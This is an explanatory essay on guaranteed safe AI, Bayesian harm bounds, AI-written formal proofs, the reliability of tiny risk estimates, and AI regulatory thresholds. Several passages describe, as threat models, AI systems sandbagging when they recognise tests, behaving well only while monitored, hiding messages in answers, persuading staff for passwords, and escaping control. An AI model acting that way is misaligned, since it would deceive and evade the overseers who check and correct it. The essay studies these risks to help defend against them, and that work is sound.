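Guaranteed safe AI is a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system, or a single action it proposes, satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound that others can check. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because its proposals take effect only if they pass verification.

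Dalrymple and colleagues grade versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Ad hoc tests |
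| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people can test | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with random details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules with learned definitions of some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
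| 5 | None needed: the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | Attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
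| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | A bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A search at level 6 or 7 would eventually find every failure, but a regulator who must decide by a given date can't tell how many are still undiscovered.

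The specification is easy to write for some systems, such as a robot that must not hit anything. It is much harder to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. Developers could specify something easier to measure instead, but a capable system might then find actions that meet the specification and still do harm.

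### How a world model yields a number

Suppose an AI system controls the cooling valve of a chemical vessel. The world model has three states, normal, hot and burst, and the vessel can change state once a minute. Engineers have justified two figures:

- A normal vessel has at most a 1 in 100 chance of becoming hot in the next minute.
- A hot vessel with its valve open has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting in the next minute, and otherwise returns to normal.

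The specification is that a vessel that starts out normal must have less than a 0.1% chance of bursting within an hour. The AI proposes to open the valve whenever the vessel is hot. The vessel can then burst only by becoming hot in one minute and bursting in the next, which has a probability of at most 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. An hour contains 59 such pairs of minutes, so

P(burst within an hour) ≤ 59 ÷ 100,000 = 0.059%.

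Adding the probabilities may overstate the total but can't understate it, so the sum is an upper bound, and the verifier approves the plan. Suppose the AI instead proposes to leave the valve shut to save coolant. A hot vessel would then stay hot, with up to a 1 in 10 chance of bursting each minute. The chance of a burst within the hour could be as high as 39%, so the verifier rejects the plan.

The bound holds only if the two figures are right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for allowing for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 1 in 100,000 and 60 steps, the allowance for a wrong model is about 0.06%. Adding this to the 0.059% gives roughly 0.12%, which is over the controller's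 limit. Engineers have to estimate ε because the proof does not supply it.

### A bound for a system that learns its world model

An AI system that runs a company would have to learn its world model from data, because nobody could write a complete one by hand. The same data usually fit several theories of how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the risk of an action without knowing which theory is true.

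The theorem uses the most pessimistic forecast among the theories that are still plausible. A committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory illustrates why. Averaging the members' forecasts is risky because the correct member may be in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic forecast of all is safe, but one member with an implausible theory could forbid everything.

Each theory starts with a prior probability, and updating it with the data gives its posterior. The user chooses δ, the chance of the bound failing that they will tolerate, and ranks the theories by posterior. They keep every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

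true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The theorem holds because the true theory generates the data, so the data seldom lower its probability by much. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory always stays among the theories kept.

In an invented example, ten theories each start with a prior of 10%, and the data have nearly ruled out six. The other four make conflicting predictions about a proposed action.

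| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.001% |
| B | 30% | 0.01% |
| C | 9% | 2% |
| D | 1% | 50% |

The posterior-weighted average is about 0.7%. For 95% confidence, δ is 5% and α must be below 0.5%. Theory D meets that threshold, so the bound is 50%. Raising α to 5% would exclude D and lower the bound to 2%, but the theorem would then require δ above 50%, so confidence in the bound would be below 50%.

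The bound may be far above the true risk, because any theory that the data haven't nearly eliminated can block an action. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million would make this caution extreme. The bound can fail with probability δ, so δ would also have to be below 1 in 100 million. In the example, α would have to be below 1 in a billion, and a theory with a posterior of 2 in a billion could then stop the AI from acting.

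The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero. That is plausible for a game with known rules but hard to establish for the whole world. For independent observations from an unchanging source, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that holds once there are enough data, but their proof doesn't show how much is needed. An AI agent that changes its surroundings doesn't collect data of that kind.

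They tested the method in a game where an agent makes up to 25 choices among ten options and an unusually high payoff causes an explosion. With α close to zero, the safeguard blocked nearly every option, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α close to one, it blocked few options and explosions were frequent. Between these extremes, the safeguard did roughly as well as simple averaging. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence required α below about 1 in 20,000, which is near the cautious extreme.

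Nobody can calculate the posteriors exactly for realistic problems. Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to approximate them and list the effect of its errors as an open problem. Unless someone can bound those errors, the result is an estimate rather than a proven bound. The agent might also learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

### What people have proved so far

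Tegmark has demonstrated a small version of the idea with addition. Researchers trained a neural network to add binary numbers, and a second tool extracted the method it had learned as Python code. A verification program called Dafny then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the training data. The proof applies only to the extracted code, so a user would run that code instead of the network. Addition has an exact definition and needs no world model. To do the same for a frontier model, researchers would have to extract code for everything the model does and define what counts as doing it correctly.

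Engineers have proved much larger programs correct, but people wrote those programs to precise specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines. A machine-checked proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, among the first major successes. In an American military research programme, attackers failed to break verified components such as seL4 on real vehicles, including a helicopter.

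Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding guaranteed safe AI since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, initially led by Dalrymple, aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying gatekeeper. In November 2025 the agency cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. ARIA (2025) explained that the programme would probably not have found a suitable team, and that the agency expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities the programme needed.

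The programme's aims had narrowed by May 2026. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan by the programme's new director, Ammann, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. One aim is to contain AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and the May plan reports no bound on the behaviour of a general-purpose AI system.

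### Cheaper proofs

Proofs like the one for seL4 took experts years, so few programs had them. AI sharply reduced that effort in 2026. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), in October the company and the verification firm Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

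OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the researchers converted the libraries' existing automated random-input tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the compiled code would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 100 million digits, so no amount of testing could have covered them all. The proof for a typical program of about 18,000 machine instructions was about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

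These proofs cover code for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. A week later, the security firms Zellic and V12 announced a proof for a complete program on x86, the more complicated design used in most personal computers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that proving the compiled program correct removes the need to trust the compiler.

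AI has made long proofs in pure mathematics cheaper too. Anthropic reports that a team of AI agents wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks, generating about six billion tokens (pieces of text). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates the cost at $300,000, based on a comparable model's list price, and contrasts this with a five-year, £1 million grant for the same task.

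Even if a proof is easy to produce, it is useful only if it proves the right theorem. Mathematicians had already written Fermat's Last Theorem in formal language, and Anthropic confirmed that its theorem matched their statement. There is no agreed formal statement of the claim that an AI system will not escape human control.

AI can also write models and specifications, but less reliably than it proves theorems about them. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a language model had to formalise a deliberately false statement: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The language model specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

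The same problem appears in models of real software. In one comparison that Tolmach and Klaus cite, frontier models wrote formal descriptions of existing programs with almost perfect syntax, but the descriptions scored only about 46% on matching the programs' behavior. In another, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics were valid code, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. A proof checker can't detect these mistakes, because it checks only that the theorem follows from the definitions.

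### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can represent the physical world in symbols accurately enough. He cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in the landing computer, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

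Dickson considers the most serious AI threats even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a DNA-synthesis machine will not make dangerous sequences. Dickson replies that researchers would have to simulate a human body over years to predict what a new virus would do. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

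Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework who now directs ARIA's programme, answered such criticisms in 2025. She argued that a world model doesn't have to be precise as long as its errors are on the safe side. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair would let it in. Such a test would also block some useful gene therapies but would not require simulating a body.

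Her answer shows that Dickson asks for more precision than a proof needs, but it doesn't fully solve his problem. Even the smaller check needs a reliable model of how proteins interact, and a DNA sequence can be dangerous in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI system could seize control only by making complicated plans that work in the real world, so if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But an attacker needs only a model good enough to find one plan that works, and such a model could exist long before one good enough for a verifier to rule out every such plan.

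They also point out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in a formal model these are at least explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. That is an advantage over an unexplained percentage, although an explicit assumption can still be false.

### Closed domains and general AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and turned down co-authorship. He objects that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but general AI when asked why guarantees are urgent. He acknowledges that different people often make the two claims. He also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He thought it sensible to plan to monitor a system in use, but pointless if one really had a guarantee.

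Ammann had already conceded part of this in the 2025 response he was commenting on. She wrote that guaranteed safe AI does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She proposed it for systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, and argued that many narrow applications could together do a lot of useful work. Secure infrastructure would also limit the damage that any other AI could do. Because the guarantee depends on the world model, her scheme monitors whether observations still match the model and switches to a simple backup controller if they don't.

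The proofs of 2026 partly answer the charge of vaporware because they cover real, widely used software, but that software is a closed domain. Ammann's defence gives good reasons to fund the research but less support to Russell and Tegmark, who want bounds for general-purpose AI. A verified electricity grid would make an escaped AI less dangerous, but it would not bound the chance of an escape.

Ammann also considered an AI system that hides messages in its answers or uses them to manipulate people. She proposed giving it problems with only one correct answer and verifying that its answer is correct and unique. If someone asks for the prime factors of a number in ascending order, the AI can only give the one right list or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information of its own choosing. This is a strong restriction, but it excludes most of what people want from AI, such as advice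 or essays, because those requests have many acceptable answers.

### Where a proved number is credible today

Proofs are most credible for software with an exact specification, such as an encryption library or the core of an operating system. Within the proof's mathematical model, the probability that the software violates its specification is zero. The main remaining doubts are about the hardware and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

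A controller for a simple physical process can have a credible probability above zero, as the chemical vessel did. Engineers need to know the physics and have measured how often disturbances occur. The guarantee is stronger if it covers a short period and a backup can take over. The AI that proposes the actions can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the verifier checks each action.

Developers can also prove things about the software that contains an AI agent, for example that the agent cannot open a certain file without a password. The proof would hold however clever the agent was, as long as the hardware worked as modelled. It would not cover an agent that persuaded an employee to type in the password.

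## How far any bound can be trusted for an open-ended system

Tests, risk models and proofs all rest on assumptions that may be false, and the people who use them can make mistakes. The chance of such an error hardly affects an estimate of 1 in 100, but it can matter more than anything in the calculation when the estimate is 1 in 100 million.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, set out the problem in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability includes the case in which the argument is flawed:

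P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an AI developer calculates a 1 in 100 million chance that its system will cause a catastrophe within a year. Reviewers see a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and think that if there is one, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. Then

(1/100,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/100 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/100,000.

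The total is 1,000 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Even if the developer reduced the calculated figure to zero, the total would still be 1 in 100,000. To bring the second term below 1 in 100 million, the reviewers would have to put the chance of a flaw below 1 in a million, or find a reason why a flaw would seldom lead to catastrophe.

Both of the reviewers' figures are invented, but 1 in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess at how often careful work contains a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if readers scrutinised every journal as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a wrong dose can kill a patient.

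A bound can be wrong because of a flaw in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 American physicists predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the reactions of one kind of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

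When the calculated risk is 1 in 100 million, doubt about the argument behind it almost always raises the total risk, because the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. When the calculated risk is 30%, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

Safety engineers have reached a similar result without estimating what happens if the argument fails. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who believes, with some doubt *x*, that a system fails on no more than a fraction *y* of occasions. In the worst case the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next occasion is at most

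*x* + *y* − *xy*.

An expert who wants to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 by arguing for 1 in 10,000 must therefore be 99.91% sure of the argument. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the expert must be more than 99.999% sure. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did. Russell's limit is 1,000 times stricter than 1 in 100,000.

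### The strangelet bounds

Particle physics is the only field in which scientists have published numerical bounds on the chance that an experiment destroys the world. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it consumed the Earth.

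Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this would not happen. They also derived bounds from the effects of cosmic rays, fast particles from space that cause similar collisions all the time. One group based its bound on the Moon having survived these collisions for 4.5 billion years, and the other on stars not exploding more often than astronomers expect.

Kent found that both groups had misread their own results. The second group wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Its bound, which was based on stars, was a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth in a ten-year run, and Kent's figure of 120 expected deaths came from it. Over 500 million years, or 50 million such runs, the bound allowed a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

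The Moon group at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that the group had been reassured by considering a collider almost certain to cause a disaster. In that case, on the group's most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it could not have survived. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

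After this criticism the Moon group dropped the reassuring words and tightened its most cautious bound to 1 in 100,000, which still allows for 60,000 expected deaths. The revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* relies on the theoretical arguments instead. Kent argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the error could hide a global catastrophe, though he did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

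The theoretical arguments also had weaknesses. Frank Wilczek, a member of the Moon group, had argued that accelerators of the time could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a further gap. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so people can't tell from the Earth's survival whether such disasters are rare or they have been lucky. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to avoid this bias by using the ages of other planets and stars, and the fact that the Earth formed fairly late in the history of the universe. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind sterilise a planet at most about once in a billion years. Assuming that accelerators are at least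 1,000 times less dangerous than cosmic rays, they put the accelerator risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction contained a "fundamental error". If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a planet's chance of surviving to a given age doesn't depend on when it formed, so the rate can't be inferred from when the Earth formed. This objection is weaker for a disaster that would destroy a whole region of space whether or not planets had formed there, and Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the date for that case. But Kent also pointed out that under sufficiently cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 shrinks to ten, which would make the bound 100 times weaker, at 1 in 10 billion. These were able physicists working on a narrow question, and their errors and disputed assumptions changed the answer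 by far more than the size of the risk they were trying to exclude.

### The check that nature supplied

The argument from cosmic rays became much stronger before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) counted the cosmic rays that have struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. It found that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10^31 in the visible universe. A separate count, *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008), agrees to within a factor of about seven for both the Earth and the Sun.

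The rule of three turns these counts into 95% upper bounds. If 100,000 programmes have not harmed the Earth, the chance of disaster in one more is at most 3 in 100,000, which is much too high to be reassuring. The Sun's survival of a billion programmes lowers the bound to 3 in a billion.

These bounds assume that cosmic-ray collisions are equivalent to LHC collisions, but the two differ in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's two beams meet head-on, so their products can be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. A tiny black hole made at the LHC might therefore stay in the Earth and grow, even if those made by cosmic rays did no harm.

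Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this in stages. Quantum theory predicts that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped any charged ones made by cosmic rays. If they lost their charge without evaporating, the outcome would depend on how gravity behaves at very short distances. In some versions, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would burn out before the Earth was destroyed. In the rest, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral ones. Astronomers observe such stars that are more than a billion years old. At each uncertain step, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to their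 conclusion.

Mangano has spoken of odds of disaster below 1 in 10^40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far larger than the estimate itself. Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but wanted more work before the LHC started. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a figure. The LHC has since run without a disaster, but it would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been 1 in 10,000.

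AI has no natural safety record comparable to the survival of white dwarfs under cosmic rays. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their bounds don't generally cover disasters that become possible only with a new technology. The nearest substitute is experience with earlier AI models. This is weaker evidence, mainly because earlier models were less capable than the next one, whereas many cosmic rays were more energetic than anything the LHC can produce.

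### Whether independent arguments help

A developer could follow Giddings and Mangano in giving several arguments for safety, so that if one is flawed, the conclusion still has support. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million. In the AI example, if the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still 1 in 100, the second term drops to 1 in 100 million and the total to about 2 in 100 million.

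This result depends almost entirely on the two arguments being independent. If the first is flawed, the second might have a 1 in 20 chance of being flawed too, because both rest on some of the same beliefs. The chance that both fail would then be 1 in 20,000, and the total would be about 1 in 2 million, which is 50 times Russell's limit.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a common pair of arguments about software: a long test without failures and a proof that the program meets its specification. In a plausible example, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the arguments were independent, would have cut it far more. They are not independent because the tester must judge which outputs are correct, and a mistake in the specification is likely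 to mislead that judgement as well as the proof. Littlewood and Wright also found that a second argument can lower confidence even when its evidence is favourable. For example, a test with no failures might suggest that the tester cannot recognise them, which would cast doubt on the specification too.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three arguments that an AI developer could make: that the model lacks the ability to do harm, that controls would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to try. If the model recognised tests without the developer knowing, it could defeat all three by hiding its abilities, doing nothing suspicious while monitored, and behaving well when someone checks whether to trust it. The arguments would be closer to independent if the case for the controls assumed that the model was capable and hostile, much as Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes do not evaporate.

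### Whether people can find the flaws

A developer can also look for the flaws. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that analysts check a model against smaller, more common accidents, and that a red team try to demonstrate a danger while a blue team tries to assess it objectively. They think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely. Barrett and colleagues want some of the people who look for flaws to come from outside the company.

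Outside criticism worked in the collider debate, where outsiders found several of the errors in the safety arguments. But it takes years and needs a question that stays the same while people study it. The challengers also had published arguments and public data to work from. An outside critic of an AI safety case would need access to the model, and might have only weeks before the developer replaced it.

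Even a thorough search leaves an unknown number of flaws. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the arguments a review process approves are flawed, someone would have to follow 30,000 approved arguments and find them all sound. Nobody has a record like that for arguments about catastrophe.

Critics of this reasoning say that it would prohibit everything, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection concerns tiny probabilities, while those people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The pencil example also shows that a very low figure can be credible when there would be no route to disaster even if the argument for the figure were badly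 mistaken.

### What open-endedness takes away

Engineers who give credible low estimates of failure risk usually know what counts as a failure. David Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that AI developers often don't. A manufacturer, for example, rates a metal rod for a certain load at a certain temperature, and a rod that bends under that load has failed. Language models have no such specification, so Manheim considers it meaningless to call one safe.

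Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that a rod is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Another observed that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe even though no standard exists for bears, and that almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99% of life on Earth. A third argued that testers' failed attempts to make a model do something dangerous are evidence about the model even without a standard. Manheim accepted much of this and offered a narrower title, roughly that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without being able to say what "unsafe" would mean in that respect.

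Defining a failure that testers can count is a serious problem for a numerical bound. People can agree that extinction is a failure, but no tester can count extinctions. Testers have to count earlier, smaller events, such as attempts to switch off a monitor, and then argue about how often those would lead to disaster. For loss of control, even the final event is hard to define, because people might hand over decisions gradually and willingly.

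Analysts also can't rely on a complete list of hazards for an open-ended system, because they can't tell how much of the danger a list covers without knowing where the system will be used.

Third, an open-ended system lacks a stable design, so each retrained model or new tool needs a new safety argument. If a developer makes 12 changes a year, and each argument has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is about a 1.2% chance that at least one of that year's arguments is flawed.

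Finally, criminals and hostile AI agents adapt, looking for ways around safeguards much as saboteurs do at a reactor. They would exploit a mistake about a safeguard, unlike a mistake about strangelets, which does not make strangelets more likely. The chance of disaster given a flaw could then be much higher than 1 in 100.

### Narrow tools, restricted agents and general agents

These losses affect some AI systems much more than others.

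| | Narrow tool | Restricted agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Model that looks for fractures in X-rays | Agent that adjusts an electricity grid through a verifier | Agent that can browse the internet, write programs and spend money |
| Definition of failure | Clear: a wrong reading | Clear for written limits, such as the load on a line | Clear only for extreme outcomes |
| List of hazards | Nearly complete | Nearly complete for approved actions, but not for ways round the verifier | Incomplete |
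| Design | Developer can freeze it | Developer can freeze the verifier and replace the AI | Changes with each new model or tool |
| Surroundings | Change slowly | Attackers adapt | Users, attackers and possibly the agent adapt |

A 1 in 100 million chance that the X-ray tool causes human extinction is a believable estimate, and probably too high. If every claim about the tool's accuracy were wrong, patients would suffer, but it would still have no way to cause extinction. The same figure for missing a fracture would not be believable, because testing could not support it.

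A very low risk figure for a restricted agent can be meaningful if it covers a named harm and the restrictions hold. Most of the evidence would then concern the verifier, the hardware and the physics of the grid, which engineers can study separately from the AI. This fits Jeffrey Snover's view that AI is one component and that safety is a property of the system people build around it. Snover is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which summarised his view in *ai safety category error* (2026). The figure would no longer apply if the operator gave the agent wider access.

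A general agent has no fixed system around it, because it is meant to act in many systems and on many people. If such an agent were capable enough to cause a catastrophe and might look for gaps in its safeguards, a cautious regulator would have to assume that any serious flaw in the safety argument could lead to disaster. The bound could then be no lower than the chance of such a flaw. With an argument as reliable as the one in the example, that chance is 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times Russell's looser limit. The agent might still be safe, but the developer could not show that it met that limit.

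## What AI laws and company policies ask for instead of numbers

The main European and American rules for frontier AI set no maximum probability of catastrophe, and neither do the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rules and policies rely mostly on things that are easier to measure than risk, such as how much computation went into training a model or what the model can do in tests.

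### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation. Developers can count this computation exactly and forecast it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. It classes general-purpose models above that level as posing "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. But two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as a filter for choosing which models to examine.

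A capability threshold is closer to the risk. One example is the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, which testers can check for. But the harm also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model and how well society is prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely this was. A company that ignores likelihood may set its thresholds too strictly.

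A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. It lets a regulator apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and lets developers use the cheapest safeguards that meet it. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found was acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. In an invented example, a regulator will accept an increase of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts believe that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance without AI is therefore 1 in 5,000, and the permitted increase is half of that. The capability threshold is the level of help that would raise each group's chance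 of success by 50%. If a new model would multiply that chance by ten, its safeguards would have to prevent about 94% of the increase.

The developer can now test for an ability instead of estimating the risk of every new model. But if there are really 200 such groups, the same capability threshold allows an increase of 1 in 1,000, and testing the model would not reveal the mistake.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them, because risk estimates are still unreliable. There are few past incidents to base estimates on, and the information needed is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have separate assessors judge each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing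 it. Exceeding a threshold could trigger more tests, or a notice to the company's board or the regulator, instead of an automatic stop. Koessler and colleagues would give the thresholds more weight if estimates became more reliable.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. This makes sense for harms that already happen. Criminals attacked computer networks before AI could help them, so it would be odd to blame a developer for all such attacks. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be stated as an absolute number, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

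However, the baseline can move. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk keeps rising although each step looks small. Suppose a company allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the one before. After 25 releases, the risk could be almost 11 times its original level without any model breaking the rule. If companies instead compare their models with each other's, the first to release a dangerous model makes the same danger look normal for the rest.

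Loss of control is different because people could not lose control of AI before powerful AI existed. The marginal risk is therefore the whole risk, unless a company includes its competitors' systems in the baseline.

Ziosi and colleagues also find no agreed way to add up a model's risks. Companies tend to judge cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers separately, so a model could pass each test while its total risk is too high. Calculating that total would require a number for each risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators dealt with a similar problem in rocket launches. The regulators once limited three hazards, including explosive debris and toxic gas, to 30 in a million each, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total.

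### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires measures that take the "severity and probability" of risks into account, but it doesn't set a maximum for either. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code allows developers to give a probability but doesn't require one. A developer may express a risk as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or simply as "moderate" or "critical".

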